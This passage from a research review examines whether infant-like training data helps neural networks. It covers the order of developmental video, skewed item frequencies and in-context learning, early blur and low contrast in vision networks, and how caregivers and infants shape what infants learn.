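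Longer training weakened the effect, and so did a different training algorithm. When Sheybani and colleagues gave the reversed network many more updates on the youngest infants' video in the last stage, it came close to the developmental network. The main experiment used plain gradient descent. With AdamW, a common alternative that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, the two orders led to comparable accuracy at recognising toys.

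These results suggest that developmental order mainly helped the network get started. An engineer could fix a slow start by training for longer or by using AdamW, which Aw and colleagues used. The effect might still matter for infants, who cannot repeat their first months. Sheybani and colleagues connect it with critical periods, times early in life when a lack of normal visual input does lasting harm. They suggest that these periods may result partly from the way early experience limits later learning, as well as from changes in the brain. Their networks make this idea plausible, but they are a poor match for lifelong damage because the network trained in reverse order could largely catch up.

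In the closest recent test of order, Aw and colleagues found that a single pass through one child's video in order of age worked about as well as ordinary shuffled training. However, they did not test the reverse order, and the recordings began when the child was nine months old, so the training data lacked the early video that had helped most in the earlier experiment.

### Many views of a few things

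Infants also see a few things much more often than others. Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, measured this for individual objects in mealtime recordings of 14 infants. On average, a single object, such as the infant's own cup, accounted for 48% of an infant's views of its category. Those views could differ greatly, since the same cup might be upside down on the floor or half hidden in the dishwasher.

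The researchers then built small training sets with a similar pattern. One pair of sets contained 1,500 pictures each of six kinds of animal face. In the uneven set, many of the pictures showed the same few animals, while the other set showed all the animals equally often. A second pair did the same for objects such as chairs and bottles. The researchers trained three types of network from scratch on each set, then tested them on animals or objects that none of the networks had seen.

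The uneven sets gave slightly better results for every type of network and both kinds of picture. This is surprising, because seeing more individuals usually helps a network recognise new ones. The researchers suggest that a network that learns how one cup's appearance varies also learns something about how other cups vary. Their experiment tested the content of the sets, but could not separate the effect of uneven numbers from the effect of seeing the same individual in many different views.

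### Bursts, skew and learning from a prompt

Uneven data can also change how a network learns. Large language models can often pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, the text a user gives them, while their weights stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning, as opposed to in-weights learning, which relies on knowledge stored in the weights during training.

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) examines which features of the training data produce in-context learning in transformers, the type of network behind large language models. The researchers used handwritten characters instead of text. Each training sequence showed eight characters with their labels, followed by another character for the network to label.

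In some sequences, which the researchers called bursty, three of the eight examples showed the same character as the final one. Other sequences used characters drawn at random. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so in a bursty sequence the network could either use the label learned earlier in training or copy it from the examples in the sequence.

The researchers used two tests to determine which method a network had learned. To test in-context learning, they gave new characters arbitrary labels, so the network could answer only by using the examples. To test in-weights learning, they asked about a familiar character that did not appear among the examples.

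Networks learned to use the examples only when the training data had both bursts and a large number of different characters. More bursts made them better at using the examples and worse at remembering labels, as did raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600. This makes sense because labels are harder to memorise when there are many characters and each is rare, while a bursty sequence already contains the answer.

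In these first experiments, no network was good at both kinds of learning. Chan and colleagues then made some characters much more common than others. If x is a character's rank, with 1 for the most common, its probability was

p(x) ∝ 1/x^α,

where α sets the amount of skew. At α = 0, all characters are equally common. At α = 1, the most common character is twice as common as the second and ten times as common as the tenth. With the 12,800 characters in this experiment, the ten most common would make up about 29% of the data.

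With no skew, the networks used the examples but did not remember labels. With strong skew, they remembered the common labels but stopped using the examples. At α = 1, which is close to the skew of words in natural languages, they did both. They did not remember the labels of rare characters at any level of skew.

The type of network mattered too. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, never did better than chance at in-context learning, even with the same data and number of weights.

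Chan and colleagues tested the effects of content, specifically how often items appear and how they cluster within a sequence. They did not test a curriculum, because the mixture of sequences stayed the same throughout training, and nothing adapted to the network. They ask whether uneven experience might also help infants become fast learners, but they did not test this. The results give engineers reason to be cautious about the common practice of evening out the categories in a training set.

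### What later studies found about skew

Later studies confirm that skew matters, but *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reports that networks can acquire in-context learning and then lose it as training continues. Moderate skew delayed the loss, but at α = 2 in-context learning disappeared altogether.

*Dual Process Learning* (2024) found that more skewed item frequencies led networks to store common items in their weights and rely on context for rare ones. The networks' ability to handle completely unfamiliar items peaked early in training and then declined. They could still use context for many items that had appeared in training, but did poorly on the rarest.

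*Eliciting In-Context Learning in Vision-Language Models for Videos* (2023) tested bursts with video and text. Models trained on randomly chosen examples instead of bursty ones improved with up to four examples in the prompt, but levelled off or got worse with more. The researchers think these models had learned to imitate the wording of the examples without using their meaning.

Exact repetition may also be important. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) counted repeated phrases in three large text collections and argues that such copies help make in-context learning stable. All four of these studies concern the content of the data. If exact copies are important, the findings may not carry over to infants' vision, because an infant who sees the same cup every day never receives exactly the same image twice.

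## Does starting with blurred, low-contrast vision improve later recognition?

Starting with degraded images can improve a network's later recognition, but blur alone has done little to improve recognition of anything except faces. The largest gains came when researchers also simulated an infant's weak sensitivity to contrast. Evidence from children who gained sight late is consistent with early blur being useful, but also with other explanations.

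These experiments use the same pictures throughout and change only their quality, following a fixed curriculum that imitates the maturation of vision. In this they differ from the experiments that trained networks on video from infants of different ages.

### Why might early blur help?

A newborn can see the rough layout of light and dark in a face, but not the fine details. In *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018) proposed that this limitation is useful. Small patches of a blurred face contain little information, so the visual system has to combine information over a large area, and it keeps doing so after sight sharpens. A child whose sight starts out sharp could rely on small details instead.

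The researchers tested the idea with convolutional neural networks, which scan an image with small filters. Each unit has a receptive field, the area of the image that can affect it. They trained networks to recognise faces using blurred images followed by sharp ones, sharp followed by blurred, only sharp, or only blurred. They tested each network on faces with varying amounts of blur.

The networks that started with blurred images developed larger receptive fields and did best across the whole range of blur. According to the National Eye Institute's *NIH-funded study proposes blurry vision in babies may guide brain development* (2018), even a fairly short period of blur enlarged the receptive fields, and later training on sharp images did not shrink them.

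### Is it the order or the blurred images themselves?

*Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima* (Katzhendler and Weinshall, 2019) repeated the experiment and found the same overall ranking. On sharp faces, however, the network trained only on sharp images beat the one that started with blur. The blur-first network scored higher overall only because the test included blurred faces, which the other network was not trained on.

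They then added a network that trained on blurred and sharp images mixed together from start to finish. It beat the blur-first network at every level of blur. The benefit in the original experiment therefore seems to come from including blurred images in the training data, not from showing them first.

Vogelsang and colleagues included blurred faces in the test because faces lose detail when they are far away. Katzhendler and Weinshall replied that a child with sharp sight sees distant faces too, so the simulation of that child should include them. They trained two networks for 500 passes through a mixture of blurred and sharp images, but first gave one of them 250 passes through blurred images alone. Despite its extra training, that network did worse at every level of blur. Starting with blur again did not help when the researchers represented distance with shrunken faces instead of blurred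 ones.

Larger receptive fields did not help either. When the researchers used each network's learned features to recognise new faces, indoor scenes and flowers, the features from sharp-only training worked better. Their standard blur was so strong that people could barely tell the faces apart. Weaker blur harmed recognition of new faces less, but still did not help.

Katzhendler and Weinshall also published a letter, *Potential upside of high initial visual acuity?* (2019). Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues maintained in their *Response to Katzhendler and Weinshall* (2019) that degraded early vision may be adaptive.

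### Children who gained sight late

The hypothesis began as an explanation for a problem with perceiving faces in people born with dense cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye. Jang and Tong (2021), in *Convolutional neural networks trained with a developmental sequence*, summarise earlier studies of patients treated between 2 and 12 months of age. Years later, these patients could notice a change to a single facial feature but had great difficulty noticing a change in how the features were arranged.

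The usual explanation is that these patients missed a critical period for seeing patterns, perhaps faces in particular. Vogelsang and colleagues instead blamed the sudden improvement after surgery, which gives children sharper sight than a newborn's, so they skip the blurred stage. Patients who had no useful sight before surgery can't show which explanation is right, because they missed both early visual experience and early blur.

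A 2024 study by Project Prakash, which treats blind children in India and studies how they learn to see, compared patients who had different amounts of sight before surgery. The 36 patients were born with dense cataracts in both eyes and had surgery at an average age of nearly 12. The researchers split them into two groups by whether their sight before surgery was better or worse than 20/850, which is roughly as sharp as a newborn's. A person with 20/850 vision has to stand 20 feet away to see what someone with normal sight can see from 850 feet.

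If early blur is what matters, patients who saw at least as well as a newborn before surgery should learn to identify both faces and objects afterward. Those who saw worse than a newborn should learn to identify objects but not faces, because their first clear view would already be sharper than a newborn's.

The researchers tested both predictions with four memory tasks. In two of them, patients studied eight faces or eight flowers and then picked the familiar one from each of 24 pairs. In the other two, they studied a face or a bicycle from three angles and then picked it out from three choices.

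The results broadly matched the predictions. Three or more years after surgery, the patients who had started with worse-than-newborn sight had improved on both object tasks but neither face task, while those who had started with better sight had improved on all four. The two groups' sight was similarly sharp after surgery, so current eyesight does not explain the difference.

Poor eyesight alone does not explain the patients' trouble with faces either. Children with normal vision wore goggles that blurred their sight to 20/200, slightly worse than the average of 20/178 in the worse-sighted group of patients at least three years after surgery. The children with goggles still did better than these patients on faces, but not significantly better on objects.

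The comparison between the two groups of patients is weaker than it looks. The samples were small, and different patients took part at different times. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved on faces compared with objects. The reported pattern comes from separate before-and-after comparisons within each group, which were not corrected for multiple testing.

The groups also differed in how much visual experience they had, not only in their exposure to blur, and better statistics could not remove this confound. Patients with newborn-like sight had spent years seeing some patterns, while the others had seen almost none. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out a critical period for faces. Another possibility is a "sleeper effect", in which very early visual input prepares the brain for abilities that appear much later.

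### Faces keep the benefit and objects lose it

Jang and Tong found a similar split between faces and objects in their network experiment. They trained one network to recognise 395 celebrities and another to recognise 1,000 categories of object. Both started with heavily blurred images, which became sharper in five stages, with blur widths of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0 pixels.

After training, the face network could still recognise blurred faces about as well as people could. It also did better than a network trained only on sharp faces when the blur was stronger than any in its own training. The object network could barely recognise blurred objects, and was hardly better than a network never trained on blur.

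At the heaviest blur, the object network correctly identified 19.2% of objects after the first stage of training but only 0.37% after the second, not far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier learning when it trains on new data without the old.

Jang and Tong traced the difference to how much each network still had to learn. The face network was nearly perfect on its training images by the second stage, so sharper images changed it little. The object network kept improving as finer details appeared, and the changes to its weights overwrote what it had learned from blurred images. Its filters shifted towards fine detail, while those of the face network stayed tuned to coarse patterns.

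Further experiments tested several other explanations. A larger network gave the same results, and so did object images adjusted to match the faces' overall balance of coarse and fine detail. The benefit also did not last when networks learned to distinguish dog breeds, bird species, or living from non-living things. Something about faces, beyond the need to tell similar things apart, seems to make coarse information sufficient.

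Early blur may help a network learn object categories, even if the network cannot recognise blurred objects afterwards. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* (Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr, 2023) reports such a benefit for ecoset, a collection of photographs of everyday things.

### Blurred images throughout training

If the object network stops recognizing blurred images because they are no longer in its training data, keeping them there should help. In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) compared four ways of training networks on about 40,500 photographs of 16 categories: with only sharp images, only blurred images, an even mixture, or images that went from blurred to sharp. They trained eight networks in each condition and also tested 170 people online.

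Networks trained on the mixture of blurred and sharp images recognised objects at many levels of blur, much as people did. Training on blurred images first and sharp ones later was barely better than training on sharp images alone, and changing the length of training or the learning rate did not help. As in Katzhendler and Weinshall's experiment with faces, the benefit came from having both kinds of image available throughout training.

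The researchers also measured shape bias, using pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a bottle with the texture of a clock. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape:

shape bias = shape decisions ÷ (shape decisions + texture decisions).

The shape-bias formula ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, so a network can have a high shape bias and still get many pictures wrong. People nearly always choose the shape, while most networks classify by texture more often. Training on the mixture increased shape bias only slightly, and going from blurred to sharp increased it even less.

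Stronger and more varied blur can have a larger effect. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight types of network on images with five equally common levels of blur, up to a width of 8 pixels, whereas Yoshihara and colleagues had mostly used a width of 4. The stronger mixture increased shape bias much more, though not to human levels. It also made the networks better at recognising noisy images and at predicting activity in the visual areas of human and monkey brains.

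Jang and Tong did not use infant vision to justify this mixture. Adults also see a lot of blur, both away from where they are looking and in things nearer or farther than the point of focus.

### Can early blur do lasting harm?

Prolonged blur can permanently damage a network's ability to recognise sharp images. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained networks to sort small photographs into ten categories. To imitate cataracts, they shrank each image from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged it again to remove fine detail. They varied the number of training passes on the blurred images, then always trained for another 160 passes on the originals.

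If the blur continued beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never fully recovered, and its final error rate could be three times as high as normal. The researchers then blurred the images for 40 passes, starting at different points in training. Blur did the most harm when it started around pass 30, while the network was still improving quickly. The same amount of blur later in training had little or no effect.

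Networks recovered fully after training on upside-down images or scrambled labels. Replacing the images with random noise did less damage than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that blur did more damage because it taught the networks that images have no fine structure, whereas noise taught them nothing about images.

To explain the loss of flexibility, they measured Fisher information, which reflects how much a small change in the weights would alter the network's output. They summarised it as

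tr(F) = E‖∇w log p(y|x)‖²,

where p(y|x) is the probability that the network gives to label y for image x, ∇w is the slope with respect to the weights, and E is an average over images and over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. This quantity rose quickly early in training and then fell, even as accuracy continued to improve. The harm from blur followed a similar rise and fall.

In networks trained on blurred images, the most influential connections were in the last layer. Influence shifted back to the middle layers, where it normally lies, if the blur ended early, but stayed in the last layer if the blur ended late. This suggests that a network can develop a way of processing blurred images that later training cannot reverse, although the evidence is only correlational.

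The damage from prolonged blur also appeared in other types of network and with Adam, a training algorithm closely related to AdamW. In Sheybani and colleagues' experiment with infant video, AdamW had largely removed the effect of order, so the damage from prolonged blur seems harder to fix.

According to the National Eye Institute's account, children who have cataract surgery might benefit if their sight improved more gradually. Achille and colleagues' results from neural networks are weak evidence about children, but they are a reason not to use added blur as a treatment without first testing how long it should last.

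### Simulating contrast as well as blur

Newborns also see colour poorly and can detect only strong differences between light and dark. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) used measurements of human sight from birth to age 25 to simulate changes in sharpness, contrast and colour together.

For sharpness, they blurred each image by an amount inversely proportional to sight at the simulated age. In an image 100 pixels wide, 20/600 vision corresponds to a blur of 4 pixels and 20/200 vision to about 1.3 pixels. For colour, they blended a grey copy with the original:

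image at age t = (1 − S) × grey + S × colour,

where S rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood.

For contrast, they split each image into waves of different widths, from broad patches of light and dark to fine ripples, and removed any wave whose power fell below a threshold:

T = Pₘₐₓ β(1 − C) ÷ max(t/λ, 1).

Pₘₐₓ is the power of the strongest wave, and C is contrast sensitivity at age t in months, on a scale from 0 to 1. β sets how high the threshold starts, and λ sets how fast it falls. With β at 0.0001, a simulated newborn with C = 0 keeps only waves with at least one ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power, and the threshold disappears as C approaches 1.

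The researchers trained networks on ecoset's 1.5 million photographs and always tested them on clear images. A conventionally trained network had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The developmental network that advanced fastest, by four simulated months per pass, had a shape bias of 0.70 and an accuracy of 65.0%. At two months per pass, shape bias rose to 0.83, but accuracy fell to 4.3 points below the conventional network's. At one month per pass, shape bias reached 0.90, within the human range, but accuracy fell further. The three developmental networks also differed in their contrast settings, so speed may not explain all of the differences between them.

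Lu and colleagues chose these versions after trying combinations of settings on a smaller collection, so the settings partly reflect what worked as well as what infants see. They then used the same settings on larger collections. Shape bias also increased in eight other types of network.

The developmental networks were also more accurate on damaged images. At the worst levels of noise, blur and bad weather, the two-month version was about twice as accurate as the usual network. It also did better against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to make a network misclassify it. Under the strongest version of one attack, its accuracy was 39%, compared with 11% for the usual network.

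To find out which limitation mattered most, the researchers simulated them separately and in combination:

| Limitations simulated | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Sharpness | 0.41 |
| Sharpness and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| Sharpness, contrast and colour | 0.85 |

Lu and colleagues argue that strong, broad waves of light and dark in an image carry an object's overall shape, while weak ones carry mostly texture. Blur leaves the weak broad waves in place, but the contrast threshold removes them. Contrast sensitivity also matures more slowly than sharpness, so it limits vision for longer.

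Each result in the table comes from a single network, but the gap between limiting contrast and limiting sharpness is large. The two limitations partly overlap. In most photographs, fine detail has much less power than broad structure, so a contrast threshold also removes a lot of fine detail. The result shows that removing weak signals this way works better than blur, but it doesn't rule out that blur also helps.

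Lu and colleagues also tested the effect of order by shuffling the stages of development. Networks trained in the normal order had a clearly higher shape bias than those trained in the shuffled order, and the researchers repeated this comparison with three networks of each kind. Order therefore had an effect beyond that of the variety of the images.

### A second test of order

In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that self-supervised learning benefited from developmental order. They trained networks on videos of objects, with the images changing from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp over the course of training. The networks also learned to give similar descriptions to neighbouring frames, which usually show the same object from slightly different angles.

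The researchers tested recognition on damaged images using an error score, where lower is better. When only colour varied, the score was 84.8 for training that went from grey to colour, 87.3 for shuffled stages, 90.8 for full colour throughout and 94.1 for colour to grey. Combining colour, blur and continuity between frames lowered the score to 72.0.

Some of the benefit of order in this test could come from recency, because networks trained in developmental order finish with clear, colourful images, while those trained in reverse finish with the most degraded ones. In a further experiment that reduces this problem, Cai and colleagues used the developmental stages for only the first 30% of training, then switched to ordinary training while keeping the continuity between frames. For comparison, they also shuffled the early stages and followed them with the same kind of ordinary training.

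These networks were of two types and were trained on SAYCam video from one child using two self-supervised methods, SimCLR and DINO. The table gives their accuracy on 26 categories of object in the child's video and their shape bias as a percentage.

| Method and network | Accuracy: ordered, shuffled, standard | Shape bias: ordered, shuffled, standard |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, convolutional | 63.0, 56.3, 54.9 | 45.1, 34.2, 41.1 |
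| SimCLR, transformer | 54.5, 50.0, 48.8 | 29.1, 21.1, 19.8 |
| DINO, convolutional | 59.9, 43.5, 52.6 | 24.0, 21.7, 19.3 |
| DINO, transformer | 55.1, 52.4, 54.6 | 19.2, 10.1, 19.1 |

The ordered version was more accurate than the shuffled one in all four cases, by 2.7 to 16.4 points. This is better evidence that order matters than the first experiment, because both versions finished with ordinary images. The ordered version's advantage over standard training was sometimes tiny. Standard training also lacked continuity between frames, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of degraded images.

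Cai and colleagues found much smaller gains in shape bias than Lu and colleagues did. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because Cai and colleagues used only three categories and a slightly different formula. But the missing contrast may explain some of the difference, since Cai and colleagues simulated only blur and colour, and Lu and colleagues also found only a small effect without contrast. On black silhouettes, where shape is the only clue, one of Cai and colleagues' four ordered networks got 41.1% correct, compared with 54.4% for its standard counterpart.

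Starting without colour may have a separate benefit. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* describes an earlier experiment in which networks trained on grey images and then colour ones performed better when colours were later changed or removed. *Training with degraded data for debiased representation in neural networks* reports that starting with grey, blurred images made networks less likely to rely on misleading cues, such as a colour that happens to accompany the right answer in training.

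### Can the results be reconciled?

Much of the conflict between the studies arises because they measured different things. In Yoshihara and colleagues' experiment, training on a mixture of blurred and sharp images beat blur-to-sharp training because a network needs to keep seeing blurred images to recognise blurred objects. Lu and colleagues mainly measured shape bias on clear images. A network can learn to use shape early and keep using it after the images become clear, even if it loses some of its ability to handle blur.

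The kind of degradation also matters. Yoshihara and colleagues found that training on blurred images before sharp ones had little effect on shape bias, and Lu and colleagues found much the same when they simulated changes in sharpness alone. Shape bias increased greatly when they simulated changes in contrast, which the earlier experiments had left out.

Duration may explain why early degradation helped recognition in some experiments and harmed it in others. Achille and colleagues' networks performed worse when severe blur lasted through the period of fastest learning. Cai and colleagues limited the degraded stages to the first 30% of training. Lu and colleagues improved the images gradually, but their networks lost accuracy when this improvement was slower. A short, gradual period of degradation looks safer than a long one with a sudden end, but the studies used images and networks that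 were too different to establish a general time limit.

The disagreement about order is harder to resolve. Lu and colleagues and Cai and colleagues found that presenting the stages in developmental order worked better than shuffling them, whereas Katzhendler and Weinshall found that a mixture worked better than starting with blur, even for faces. Katzhendler and Weinshall's mixture combined sharp images with one strong level of blur, while the newer studies shuffled a whole series of stages and changed more than blur.

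People start with degraded vision and then see a mixture of clear and degraded images for life, since adults still see blur at the edge of vision and in things that are out of focus. The closest match in a machine would be a network trained first on degraded images and then on a mixture of clear and degraded ones. It should be compared with a network trained on the mixture from the beginning. Katzhendler and Weinshall made that comparison using blur and found that the early stage did harm. Repeating it with low contrast would show whether the benefit that Lu and colleagues found remains when the comparison network is also trained on degraded images throughout.

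## How do caregivers and infants adjust what the infant learns from?

Caregivers adjust their speech to the words a child knows and to the sounds the child has just made. Infants also influence their own input by babbling, moving around and looking away from something once they have little left to learn from it. An experiment on babbling shows that the timing of a caregiver's response can affect what an infant learns. But children in communities where adults seldom address them directly still learn to talk at about the usual age, so children do not seem to need large amounts of speech addressed to them.

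### Shorter sentences before a first word

*Exploring Word Learning in a High-Density Longitudinal Corpus* (Roy, Frank and Roy, 2009) distinguishes coarse tuning from fine tuning. In coarse tuning, caregivers match their speech to a child's general ability. In fine tuning, they adjust the sentences containing a particular word to how well the child knows it.

The researchers looked for both in recordings of a single child. Deb Roy's family fitted their home with 14 microphones and 11 cameras and recorded from the child's birth to age three. The analysis covers ages 9 to 24 months, for which transcribers had finished 72 days, or about one day a week. After removing overlapping or unclear speech and speech whose speaker was uncertain, the researchers had about 400,000 words. They found 517 words that the child began to say during this period.

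The caregivers' speech showed evidence of coarse tuning. The mother, father and nanny all used shorter and shorter sentences until the child began combining words at about 16 months, and then used longer ones. The average length of the child's utterances each month correlated with that of each caregiver's, at between 0.55 and 0.62.

To test for fine tuning, the researchers tracked the length of caregivers' sentences containing each word the child learned, in the months before and after the child first said it. For all three caregivers, these sentences became shorter as the month of first use approached. They did not become longer afterwards.

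A larger study by Odijk and Gillis (2020), *Fine lexical tuning in infant directed speech to typically developing children*, did find a later rise. It followed 30 Belgian children learning Dutch, with monthly recordings from 6 to 24 months of age. Parents' sentences containing a given word averaged about 4.4 words in the month the child first said it. The fitted curve implies that these sentences had averaged a little over five words one year earlier, so parents shortened them by less than one word on average. After the child first said the word, the sentences grew longer again, and the increase was greater for children with larger vocabularies.

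The later rise is therefore less certain than the earlier fall. Roy and colleagues studied only one child, and Odijk and Gillis transcribed only 20 minutes a month, so some children had probably been saying a word for weeks before it appeared in a transcript. As with the children who had cochlear implants, it is also unclear whether the caregivers influenced the children or the children influenced the caregivers.

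### Saying more about unfamiliar words

An experiment can avoid some of this uncertainty by asking parents beforehand which words their child knows. Leung, Tunkel and Yurovsky (2021) did this with 41 parents and their roughly two-year-old toddlers in *Parents Fine-Tune Their Speech to Children's Vocabulary Knowledge*. The child saw three animals on a tablet. The parent saw only the name of one of them and had to help the child pick it. Each animal was the target twice. Half of the animals had names that children usually learn early, and half had names they usually learn later, such as "leopard".

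Leung's doctoral thesis reports that parents used more words when talking about animals they thought their child did not know, even after the researchers allowed for how hard each name was for children in general. The effect was large by convention (standardised effect size d = 0.98), but the estimate was imprecise, with an interval from 0.34 to 1.61. The child's total vocabulary had no clear effect on how much parents said.

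The extra words often described the animal, such as "spotted" for a leopard, or compared it with something familiar, such as a cat. Children picked the right animal 75% of the time when their parent thought they knew it and 55% of the time when their parent thought they didn't. Guessing would give 33%. For animals that parents thought were unfamiliar to their child, children chose correctly more often when the description was longer.

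Parents also learned from the child's mistakes. If a child failed to pick an animal that the parent had thought was familiar, the parent gave a longer description the next time (d = 0.24). This is adaptive in the strict sense, because the parent could discover the mistake only during the game. Parents did not shorten their descriptions when a child correctly picked an animal they had thought was unfamiliar. Leung suggests they had good reason not to, since a child who picks the "spotted leopard" may know only the word "spotted".

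As in the home recordings, parents in the game used longer sentences for words the child did not yet know. This suggests that adapting to a child does not always mean simplifying. A parent whose child doesn't know "leopard" has to say more to be understood. The parents in the game still used the animal's name on about 94% of trials, so the child usually heard the new word together with a description of what it meant. The experiment did not test whether children learned any of the names.

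According to Kish's account for Carnegie Mellon University, Yurovsky has suggested that language models might also do better with data matched to what they are ready to learn.

Adults make some adjustments for children in general, without needing to know the particular child. *Brown Bear, Brown Bear, What Do You See?* (2026) reports that adults use more unnecessary colour words when speaking to children than to other adults. These words may help children find an object. Among adults who had a child as their partner, being a parent made no detectable difference.

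Parents do not adjust everything about their speech. *Parent Speech in Free Play Is Guided by Infant Attention* (2026) found no difference between the kinds of speech parents used in free play when they and the infant attended to the same object and when they attended to different ones. The game required parents to make themselves understood, which may have led them to adjust more than they would in ordinary play.

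### How responses change babbling

Infants influence adults' speech before they can say any words, and they can learn from adults' responses. In *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning*, Goldstein and Schwade (2008) asked mothers of 9½-month-olds to respond in set ways. In the contingent condition, the mother spoke just after her infant babbled. In the noncontingent condition, the timing of her speech did not depend on when the infant babbled.

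*Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes how some mothers responded to their infants with a long vowel and others with a word that alternated consonants and vowels. Infants who heard contingent vowels began to produce more fully voiced vowels, while those who heard contingent words produced more consonant-vowel syllables. Infants who heard noncontingent speech did not adopt their mothers' patterns.

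The infants in the contingent condition picked up the general pattern of what they heard, such as a consonant followed by a vowel, but used different sounds from their mothers'. This small case of generalisation happened within the experiment.

Of the research on caregivers described so far, this experiment comes closest to isolating responsiveness. Both groups heard similar sounds, so the content of the speech cannot easily explain why only one group learned. Replaying one learner's adaptive curriculum to another also tests the effect of responsiveness. However, the experiment found a rapid change in babbling and does not show that contingent responses lead to better speech months later.

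*An Association Between Phonetic Complexity of Infant Vocalizations and Parent Vowel Hyperarticulation* summarises several other experiments that found effects at younger ages. Five-month-olds vocalised less when adults stopped responding, and contingent responses led infants of three and eight months to make more mature sounds.

Infants can also vocalise more when the response comes from a device rather than a person. In *Did I just do that?*, Keren‐Portnoy, Daffern and colleagues (2021) gave six-month-olds a tablet that showed colourful shapes when the infants made a sound. Within five minutes, the infants were vocalising more often. The shapes gave them no speech to imitate, so contingency alone may be enough to encourage babbling, while learning a new sound pattern also requires an example of it.

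As infants' babbling matures, they get more responses. According to the Acoustical Society of America's *The Birds and the Babies*, adults respond more often to strings of several syllables than to single syllables. An infant who produces a longer string is therefore more likely to hear speech right afterwards, which may help the infant improve further.

### Surprise and learning progress

Infants who cannot yet speak or crawl can still choose what to look at and when to look away. One explanation for their choices is that they seek a suitable amount of surprise. Another is that they seek learning progress, which some machine learning systems also use to choose their tasks.

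Surprise depends on how unlikely an event seemed beforehand. If the learner gave it probability p, then

surprise = −log₂ p,

measured in bits. An event with a probability of ½ carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of ⅛ carries 3 bits.

Learning progress can be defined as the amount by which an event changes the learner's expectations. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of outcome i before and after the learner updates them, one measure is

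learning progress = Σᵢ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/pᵢ).

Suppose a toy pops up on the left or the right of a screen. The infant at first expects both sides equally. It estimates the chance of "left" as the number of times the toy has appeared there plus 1, divided by the total number of appearances plus 2. If the first eight appearances are all on the left, the estimate is 9/10.

| What the infant has seen | What happens next | Surprise (bits) | Learning progress (bits) |
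|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Left | 1.00 | 0.082 |
| 8 left, 0 right | Left | 0.15 | 0.0007 |
| 8 left, 0 right | Right | 3.32 | 0.044 |
| 49 left, 49 right | Left | 1.00 | 0.00007 |

Surprise is the same in the first and last rows, but the infant learns more than a thousand times as much in the first. A toy that appears at random stays surprising even when the infant has nothing left to learn about where it will appear. An infant would therefore keep watching it if they were seeking surprise, but not if they were seeking learning progress.

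### When infants look away

In 2012, Celeste Kidd, Steven Piantadosi and Richard Aslin showed 7- and 8-month-olds sequences of events on a screen and used a mathematical model of an ideal learner to calculate how surprising each event should be, given the events before it. Infants were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very surprising. The researchers suggested that infants avoid wasting effort on events that are too simple or too complex.

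In 2020, Francesco Poli and colleagues distinguished the effects of surprise and learning progress on infants' attention. They showed infants sequences that differed in predictability and used a similar model to calculate learning progress, or how much each event should improve the infants' expectations. Surprise helped explain how long infants looked at individual events, while learning progress helped explain how long they stayed with a sequence. Infants tended to keep watching a sequence while they could still learn from it.

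The two accounts overlap but differ. Infants who seek learning progress could end up preferring intermediate surprise if very surprising events are usually random or too complicated to learn from. But the third row of the table shows that a very surprising event can also bring a lot of learning progress. If infants look away from such events, the simple measure of learning progress cannot explain why.

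A recent model of habituation, the decline in looking as something becomes familiar, explicitly represents the decision to look away. Each moment of looking gives a simulated learner one noisy sample of a picture. Before taking another sample, the learner estimates how much it would learn from it and how much it could expect to learn by looking elsewhere, then usually chooses the option with the higher estimate. Because each sample is noisy, the learner can keep learning from even a single still picture for several seconds.

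To test the model, researchers showed 103 infants aged 7 to 10 months an animated animal up to nine times, then measured how long they looked at the same animal or a new one. Infants looked steadily less at the familiar animal the more often they had seen it, and after eight or nine showings they looked longer at a new one. The model matched this pattern in infants and in 470 adults. Its best fit to the infants used noisier samples than its best fit to the adults, which could help explain why infants take longer to lose interest.

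The experiment found no sign that looking peaked after an intermediate amount of exposure. This does not directly contradict Kidd and colleagues' result, because they showed a stream of different events while this experiment showed one animal repeatedly. An unfamiliar animal is also easy to learn about, whereas an improbable event in a long sequence may not be.

These experiments measured what infants chose to look at but did not test whether choosing helped them learn. To find out, researchers could let one group of infants control how long each picture stays on the screen and show another group the same pictures for the same lengths of time without giving them control.

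### Steps, falls and varied paths

Infants who can move have more control over what they experience. In 2012, Karen Adolph and colleagues found that infants aged 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour during free play. At that rate, six hours of play would add up to about 14,000 steps and 100 falls.

The infants mostly walked in short bursts along winding paths. New walkers fell about as often as experienced crawlers but travelled farther and faster, so an infant who already crawls well has a reason to switch to walking. As the infants gained walking experience, they took more steps and fell less.

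Ori Ossmy, Adolph and others used simulated robots in 2018 to test whether such varied practice helps. They trained one team of football-playing robots to walk along paths recorded from infants, and other teams to walk along straight lines, circles or squares. Over 1,000 matches, the team trained on infants' paths consistently beat the others. In a second tournament between teams trained on different sets of infant paths, the team trained on the most varied set did best.

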